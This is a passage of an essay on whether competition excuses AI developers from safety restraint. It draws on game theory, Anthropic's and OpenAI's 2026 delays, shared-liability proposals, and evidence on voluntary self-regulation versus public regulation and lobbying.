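Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate by taking care: they trust each other to do so, gain a lot when everyone does, lose little by being careful when others are not, gain little by being careless when others are careful, and expect a bad result if everyone is careless. Repeated interaction also helps, because a company that cheats now may face retaliation later. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt.

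Two of their warnings seem more pressing now than in 2019. Close competitors find it harder to cooperate, since a company can lose its lead through a small delay. Very rapid progress also makes the race more like a game played only once, with less time to build trust or retaliate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

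Other industries show that competition needn't ruin safety. Drug companies want to be first to market, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues also note that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose serious penalties.

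Neither game shows that going fast is permissible. The payoffs count only what each outcome is worth to the two companies, not to everyone else a catastrophe might kill. The paper mostly assumes that companies care only about profit, in order to study a bad case, but its authors don't believe this and warn that treating companies that way can make it come true. An executive who tells her staff that the market leaves them no choice may be helping to turn her company into one that cares only about profit.

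### What competition can justify

Competition excuses some conduct that would otherwise be unkind. A bakery may take so many customers from the one across the road that it has to close, and nobody thinks the first bakery should have baked worse bread to prevent that. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), accepts this because competition on price and quality generally leaves society better off. But he argues the same justification doesn't cover profits from market failures, such as pollution a factory's neighbours have to live with or a defect customers can't detect. Laws against such conduct always have gaps, because legislators can't foresee everything and some rules would cost too much to enforce, but Heath thinks companies shouldn't exploit those gaps.

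Wayne Norman reaches a similar view in "Business Ethics as Self-Regulation" (2011). He argues that the principles that justify regulating companies should also guide them in cases the regulations don't cover. If a government bans one toxic solvent because it poisons rivers, a company shouldn't switch to an equally toxic one that isn't banned yet.

This argument applies well to catastrophic risk from AI. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are not the developer's customers, and even customers can't tell how dangerous a model is. A developer may therefore compete by offering a cheaper or more useful model, but not by saving money on tests needed to protect strangers. On this view, it matters little that no statute requires the three months, because the reason for having such a statute already applies.

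But a regulation binds every developer, while a developer that follows an unwritten rule may be the only one following it. The imaginary statute is meant to make people safer, so if one company's compliance would let a more dangerous company take over the market, the statute's purpose counts against complying alone. Heath's and Norman's arguments show why a developer can't treat profit as a sufficient reason to exploit a gap in the regulations, but they don't show that its restraint will make people safer.

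### Would a worse developer take its place?

In a hypothetical case, releasing a model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If its developer pauses, a rival may release a model in its place that carries a 2% risk. The risk after a pause is 2% multiplied by the probability of that replacement, so pausing reduces the risk only if the probability is below 50%. If it is 25%, pausing halves the risk to 0.5%, but if it is 75%, pausing raises the risk to 1.5%.

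Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on how much more dangerous the rival's model is. If the two models were equally dangerous, the pause would lower the risk unless replacement were certain. If the rival's were four times as dangerous, the pause would lower the risk only if *p*, the probability of replacement, were below a quarter. A developer that uses this defence is therefore usually claiming to be safer than its rivals. Two leading developers could each claim to be safer than the other, and at least one of them would be wrong.

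The argument also requires the rival's model to replace the first developer's. If the rival was going to release its model anyway, its 2% risk is there whether or not the first developer pauses. The total risk is then about 3% with both models on sale and 2% with only the rival's. "They will do it anyway" is therefore an argument for pausing, as long as the pause doesn't make the rival hurry or bring its model enough extra use to make it more dangerous.

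A delay is harder to justify than a permanent pause in one respect, because the developer still releases the delayed model. Suppose three months of testing would cut that model's risk from 1% to 0.4%, but with probability *p* the delay would lead a rival to release a model with a 2% risk that nobody would otherwise have released. The total risk is then about 0.4% + *p* × 2%, which is below the original 1% only if *p* is below 30%. To justify skipping the tests, the developer would still have to show that waiting three months had at least a 30% chance of producing an additional dangerous model, which is fairly hard to show.

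If the evidence really put *p* at 60% in the first case, the developer would have a serious defence. Everyone would face a 1.2% risk if it paused and a 1% risk if it released. People who cared only about their own safety would prefer the release, so the developer could justify it to them without mentioning its profits. The safe captain might likewise take a few extra passengers to stop the other boat from sinking, if he explained this to the people already on board and they agreed. But he should first shout to the harbour master, and someone else should also estimate how many passengers the other boat can carry.

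### What happened in 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the early versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. GovAI describes the main justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

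The original promise may have been less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views from inside the company, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. On that reading, the promise was already part of a stag hunt, in which Anthropic would take care but reserved the right to stop if no other developer did the same.

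Falling behind is bad for Anthropic, but it is bad for the public only if Anthropic's position makes AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that it does, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He also asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those employers then nearly always become much more interested in those practices. This would raise the value of being careful alone in the table, because a careful company that loses some sales may gain better engineers.

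Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anyone who relies on it has to weigh the benefit of rivals copying safer practices against the harm of rivals matching the extra speed. Amodei doesn't quantify either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefit isn't worth the extra speed, because he regards even Anthropic's best practices as badly inadequate.

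By the autumn, both leading companies had accepted some delay. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in its 30 November statement, "People must remain in control of the future", that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

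On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. He said the main reasons were to improve security for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developer intends. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei denied a security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

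These delays make it hard for either company to say that it can't exercise any restraint. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before its announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time.

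Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, adds that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the products that bring in money arrived on schedule. It also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. None of this shows that a struggling developer could withstand a six-week delay, or that Anthropic could withstand a year-long one.

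### Could the rivals see it?

It is much harder to tell whether the delays lowered the total risk. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. That matters in a stag hunt, because a company that waits in secret gives its rivals no more reason to wait than one that doesn't wait. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants shared standards that would stop more cautious companies from losing out.

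Amodei's September essay was partly an attempt to solve this problem. In it, he made one unilateral commitment, to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The rest of his plan depends on others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states.

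Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. So one company acted alone on a useful measure that required little sacrifice, and its main rival promised to follow. But Mowshowitz says that neither has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The wider agreement will be harder to reach. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump rejecting the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

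The November essay shows how much longer Anthropic would wait if other developers had to wait too. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary wait almost indescribably small. He supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half.

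If safety requires a 60-day wait, Anthropic has to explain why it waits only 14. Saying that no law requires more is not enough, for the reasons Cohen gave. Saying that rivals would overtake it might be enough, but Anthropic would have to show either that the extra wait would ruin the company or that a more dangerous developer would take over. The 14-day wait may be a trial of a procedure that nobody has used before. If so, Anthropic should be able to say what result would lead it to lengthen the wait before Congress acts.

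Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic set their pace. It also weakens competition as an excuse for Anthropic itself, because the leading company can most easily wait.

### Can a company stay careful?

The people who finance, supply and work for a developer may not let it wait for long, even if it wants to. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a careful company because it plans to save money by making the company careless. A shareholder who owns one share in a million may dislike the plan, but she sells because she knows her decision won't affect the outcome. The directors foresee this and abandon the costly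 precautions themselves, to keep such bidders away. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people by giving their boards unusual freedom from shareholders. Both still depended on scarce engineers and on large technology companies with a stake in their future profits, groups the chapter calls "superstakeholders". When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and the staff soon got him reinstated. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, though the pressure they can apply depends on their voting rights.

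This theory predicts events like the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment in February, but not the six-week delay after the listing. Two events can't settle the matter, especially as the company had already told investors about the delay in October. The company's prospectus also warned them, according to Tech Trenches, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Such a warning may protect the company's freedom to be careful, because people who buy the shares can't later claim they weren't told of the risk.

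Amoral drift explains why restraint may not last, but it doesn't excuse the people who give it up. The shareholder with one share in a million is right that selling it changes nothing, but an executive at one of the two leading developers can't say the same about a release. If she expects her successors to face more pressure, she has a reason to make careful conduct hard to reverse while she still can, for example by giving outside evaluators a contractual right to publish their findings.

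### Making each company pay for the others

Another response to the competition defence is to change the payoffs in the table so that developers no longer gain by going fast. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Ben Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should have to pay the rest. He models the scheme on the funds through which American insurance companies cover claims against failed insurers.

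If a developer causes $500 billion of damage but has only $100 billion, ordinary liability law would leave the victims $400 billion short. Under Friedman's scheme, the other developers would cover that $400 billion according to how risky each of them was, so a company with a tenth of their combined risk would owe $40 billion. Each company would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety as well as its own. A developer with a good filter against pathogen design, for example, would want its rivals to install it. Companies might also agree on safety practices and audits, or insure one another if they met certain standards.

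Shared liability may seem unfair because it makes careful companies pay for a careless one's disaster. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says in his November essay that responsibility should follow fault, and shared liability departs from that. Friedman could answer that in the simplest version, the other companies pay nothing until the company at fault has run out of money. Otherwise, the victims would bear the remaining cost, and they are even less to blame. Making the company at fault pay first also limits the danger that developers will take more risks because they expect others to pay, since a company would still be risking its own survival.

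Measuring risk is a more practical difficulty. Friedman suggests estimating each company's share from inputs such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Three months of extra testing would change none of these directly. A careful company and a careless one of the same size would owe the same amount, so companies would gain more from being small than from being safe. The formula would work better if it also used embedded evaluators' findings, provided they had the access they need.

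A large enough catastrophe could still bankrupt the whole industry. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. His proposal also needs courts willing to hold developers liable. So he presents it as an addition to other rules. For the worst risks, it would have to accompany a measure that applies before any harm occurs, such as the compulsory waiting period that Amodei wants.

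Developers could try a small version of these ideas without a new law. One could sign a public promise to wait 60 days after each major advance if its two closest rivals signed too. Outside evaluators would confirm that all three kept the promise. Lawyers would have to check the agreement against competition law, but Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety could plausibly be legal. If the rivals refused, the developer would know more about the race it was in. It would still have to decide what to do about its own model, but it could no longer excuse not waiting by saying that nobody had proposed it.

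## Does a developer's own restraint help or hinder public regulation?

People who want a law may still object when a developer does the three months of testing voluntarily, because a public that sees careful companies testing their models properly may stop asking legislators to make every company do so. This was part of Ferretti's worry when he warned that self-regulation can delay justice. If he is right, the two duties conflict even for a company with enough money for both, because acting directly makes the law less likely.

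Restraint could also help a law pass. A legislator who wants to require three months of testing has to answer lobbyists who say no company could survive it. If one company has already done the testing and stayed in business, the legislator can cite it as a counterexample and use its written procedure as a first draft of the statute.

Earlier we imagined four developers with a combined 4% annual risk of catastrophe. One developer's safeguards would cut that risk by 0.2 percentage points, and a law would cut it by 2 points. The safeguards would do more harm than good only if they lowered the law's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. If the law would last three years and the safeguards only one, that threshold falls to about 3.3 points. Most of the evidence on how much voluntary restraint affects the chance of regulation comes from environmental policy.

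### Do voluntary programmes reduce demand for law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom demand environmental rules, responded when companies restrained themselves through voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

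The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita make a similar complaint about corporate promises in general. They warn that promises to look after workers, customers and other stakeholders raise "illusory hopes" that could deflect pressure for laws to protect these groups (quoted in Kovvali, 2023, *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform*).

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on whether people became more or less willing to support a law after companies adopted the practice it would require, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. They found that company announcements could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

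These findings are compatible. A supermarket's announcement may alert people who have never thought about how hens live to a problem, while a modest voluntary scheme may persuade people who already want a strict law that it is no longer worth fighting for. A developer's delay could have either effect. It might reassure people that the company is careful, or alarm them because a company that gives up three months of sales over a danger must think the danger is real.

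Polls suggest that voluntary safety measures alone don't satisfy most Americans. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Similarly, 62% preferred government-led safety standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries evaluated regulations with varying features. On average, they favoured government authority over private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

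Neither result shows whether a developer's restraint weakens support for a law. People can prefer required review when a pollster offers them both options, and still lose interest in the subject after reading that the companies have it under control. To find out, researchers would have to tell a random half of their respondents about a real AI safety programme and compare their answers with the other half's.

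Delaying a release for testing could reassure people, and so weaken their support for regulation, only if they hear about it. A developer could therefore avoid the problem by keeping quiet, but its rivals would then have no reason to wait too. The developer would do better to announce the delay and explain its limits, for example that it could abandon the practice next year and that its competitors have promised nothing.

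*Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses an economic model to show that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The saving may justify a slightly later rule for many environmental problems, but a year's delay in regulating catastrophic risk could matter far more than the cost of running a regulator.

### The chemical industry's experiment

If a voluntary programme works as well as the law it replaces, the public may not lose much. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one of the best-studied tests of this. The industry's American trade association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

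Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required companies to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

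King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used official toxic emissions reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

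The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but weaker reason to think it slowed them down. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, it did some good, though not in the way intended.

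They also describe how a voluntary code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a code, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, which helps outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. If every company signs the same code and nobody checks compliance, they all look alike to outsiders. A developer that sincerely supports a vague industry standard may therefore be protecting its least careful rival from public pressure.

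Askell and colleagues suggest that self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry because it had a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox add that the industry's self-regulatory body had fewer members, who competed less. That body twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those plants had to shut down. Voluntary standards and law can therefore strengthen each other, but in this case the law was already in place.

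### What did AI companies do with their promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later joined them. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

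The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect. A high score is also hard to interpret, because the company might have done the same things without promising anything.

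The study is more convincing about the design of the commitments. Wang and colleagues found that the wording was often vague and that nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. They recommend precise promises that suit each company's role and that outsiders can verify, for instance through a report after six months. These changes would answer much of King and Lenox's complaint about Responsible Care, although a report without penalties still wouldn't compel companies to keep their promises.

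The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed laws to replace them. The commitments may have contributed to the delay, but Congress is also slow on many subjects on which companies have made no commitments.

### How much carries over to AI?

The environmental studies provide better evidence about the politics of AI than about its dangers. Voters and legislators have limited attention whatever the subject, so a promise that reassures them about packaging could plausibly reassure them about AI too. In both industries, a company's reputation also depends on its competitors' conduct. A disaster at one careless AI developer could lead to regulation of all of them, which gives the others a reason to jointly promise improvement.

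But environmental programmes usually deal with ongoing harms. Chemical plants release pollution every day, so King and Lenox could see whether it was falling. They had a decade of official data on one of America's most closely measured industries, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. An AI developer might avoid a catastrophe for ten years through good safeguards or through luck, and its record would look the same either way.

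AI would be easier for outsiders to inspect than the chemical industry, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. AI resembles nuclear power in this respect, but its leading companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and in most of the United States no regulator comparable to the nuclear industry's oversees them.

### Can a weak law make AI less safe?

Passing a law isn't always an improvement. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a theoretical case in which two companies build one product. A developer first makes a general-purpose model and chooses how much to spend on safety and performance. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the model, can spend more on both, and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

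A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Suppose the two companies split the product's revenue equally. Each point of safety adds $100 to that revenue, and adding *x* points costs a company $*x*². Each company then adds 25 points, because a 26th would cost it $51 and earn it only $50. The table shows what happens under different legal minimums.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
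|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| Final product: 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Developer's model: 30 | 30 | 25 | 55 | $1,850 | $2,125 |
| Developer's model: 30; final product: 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | $2,100 | $2,100 |

A minimum safety level of 40 for the final product reduces its safety from the 50 that the companies were already reaching. The rule lets the developer spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must now reach 40 without help. The developer earns more, and the specialist earns much less. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their model with this type of cost, some weak rule has these effects, provided that both companies would otherwise invest in safety and performance.

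The effect can't occur when the rule applies only to the developer. When suitable minimums apply to both companies, as in the last row, safety and both companies' profits rise. Neither company would make that much effort on its own, because it would bear the whole cost of its extra effort and receive only half the revenue.

These results describe incentives in a model, not the effects of any actual law. The model also assumes that safety can increase revenue, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who aren't customers. Still, the model gives us a reason to be suspicious when a developer supports regulating only the uses of AI. The developer may be right that a hospital knows more about medical risks, but such a rule could also let the developer pass the cost of safety on to the hospital. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers, so this result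 gives no reason to expect those laws to backfire.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical promises that companies make mainly to look responsible and avoid regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge about the European Commission's expert group on AI, to which he had belonged. Many of its 52 members came from industry. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he complained that the final guidelines had softened it. He thought companies were promoting ethical debate to delay regulation.

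In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti replies that some critics of ethics washing have gone too far and now dismiss ethics itself as public relations. She thinks moral philosophy is still useful for judging what companies and governments do. We need it to explain what is wrong with ethics washing, and to recognize when a law is unjust.

Another reply is that motives don't matter if the work is good. If a developer tests its model only to impress a Senate committee, and finds a fault that would have helped someone make a pathogen, fixing it protects people just as well as if the developer's motives had been sincere. Motives matter more for whether the testing continues. A company that tests to prevent a law has less reason to keep testing once the bill fails, so outsiders should ask what would keep it from stopping.

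The charge is also easier to make against a company that publishes principles than against one that gives up three months of sales. Publishing principles costs almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that a company is sincere. A costly delay is better evidence, though a large company might still accept one delay to avoid a permanent rule.

### What have developers supported?

A developer could try to avoid the problem by both restraining itself and supporting a law. In practice, developers have supported institutions in several ways.

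Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks before it became law. It said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed, such as publishing a safety framework. Voluntary practices can thus serve as a draft for legislation. A company that already publishes a framework has little to lose from a law requiring one, though the law does prevent it from quietly abandoning the practice and requires rivals to publish one too.

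In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI instead asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have served the reasonable aim of avoiding the same paperwork three times, but it would also have given California less to enforce.

When New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, both companies expressed support for it while also calling for federal legislation. By then, a political group called Leading the Future was campaigning against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the group started with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's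 money was not OpenAI's, but he helps direct the company, and legislators may pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to OpenAI's statement of support.

In February 2026, Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic could say that a careful company can't let a fund five times as large go unopposed. That may be true, but developers, or people connected with them, are now paying for both sides of an argument about how to regulate developers.

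Some proposals would also create private bodies with public functions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. A developer that backed the bill would have supported an institution and reduced its own liability. Certification might have been strict enough to justify the legal defence, but a certifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405, another California bill, deals with part of this problem by having AI auditors enrol with the state and limiting their conflicts of interest.

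In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This looks like what Ferretti recommends, but, as with the FRONTIER Act, much depends on what happens to state laws. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had already accused a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan of replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling", and said this would give OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic more power. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress passed federal rules. A developer that asks for national rules should therefore say whether it would still want them if states could set stricter ones.

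Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, because an informed outsider might notice the kind of thing Responsible Care's members could hide. But an auditor without a regulator behind it can do little about a company that ignores its findings. Most of the leading American developers have signed the accord, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for law most when a whole industry joined. Its signatories therefore have a particular reason to keep telling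 Congress that the accord isn't enough.

### When a company helps to write its own rules

This history creates a problem for institutionalism. Ferretti gives governments priority partly because they can settle disagreements democratically and let the public check the results. But if a developer pays for legislators' campaigns, supplies most of their evidence and drafts the bill, the statute may reflect the developer's view of acceptable risk, and the developer can then say it is only obeying the law.

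*For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, shows that companies sometimes want stricter standards for their own products and can get them by choosing what scientific information to provide. For example, a manufacturer might welcome a ban on its old product if it alone has a replacement ready. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that some companies do more than the law requires to trigger tougher regulation that will raise their rivals' costs.

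A developer may support a rule out of self-interest even when the rule costs it money, because the rule may burden smaller rivals more. An audit that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The larger company might accept that expense to get rid of a competitor. Support for a rule is a better sign of good faith when the rule costs the company more, relative to its size, than it costs its rivals. For example, a leading developer could support a levy that rises with computing power, or a waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models.

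Many Americans suspect AI companies' motives for proposing regulation. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43% thought industry-proposed rules were primarily meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were primarily meant to protect the public. About 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and a third weren't sure. The poll measures trust, not the quality of any particular proposal, but a law that people regard as the industry's own will do less to settle which risks are acceptable.

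A developer's support would be easier to accept if the public could see all of it. The developer could publish the amendments it requests and the political groups it pays, including those its trade associations pay on its behalf. It should also give legislators evidence that hurts its case. If its tests show that a proposed standard would miss a serious fault, it should say so even when the standard would be convenient for it. Competing developers, independent researchers and groups that oppose the bill should be able to examine the same evidence, with only dangerous details removed.

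Employees may know as much about a model as the executives do, but they don't decide what the company tells Congress. When employees speak publicly in their own names, as in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, legislators can compare their account with the company's. Many employees own shares in their company, so they aren't neutral either. Even so, a developer that says it supports public oversight should not punish staff who contradict its lobbyists.

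### Should developers stay out of rule-making?

Some people would prefer developers to have no part in writing the rules. If a company discloses that it has given $20 million to a political group, the public learns about the donation but still lacks the money to respond on the same scale. One precedent for excluding companies is the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests, because a company that profits from cigarettes can't advise fairly on how many people should smoke.

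The comparison with tobacco is weaker when it comes to information, because scientists can study smokers without a cigarette company's permission but can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. If developers said nothing, legislators might write a testing rule that no laboratory could carry out or that missed the most dangerous faults. And because silence would be voluntary, the most scrupulous companies would withdraw and leave the others to speak for the industry.

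Giving evidence is different from applying political pressure. A developer can answer a committee's questions in public, give a regulator access to its models and explain what three months of testing found without paying for anyone's election. It has a duty to give this help because nobody else can. Campaign money gives legislators no information about the model, and plenty of other people can provide it. Anthropic's donation is therefore harder to defend as part of a duty to support institutions than its endorsement of SB 53, even if the candidates the donation helps are right about AI.

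A developer might answer that its evidence will achieve nothing if its opponents' spending determines who sits on the committee. If so, the developer has a reason to support limits on political spending by every AI company, including itself. It could offer to stop spending if its rivals and their investors do the same, which would also cost it less than trying to outspend them.
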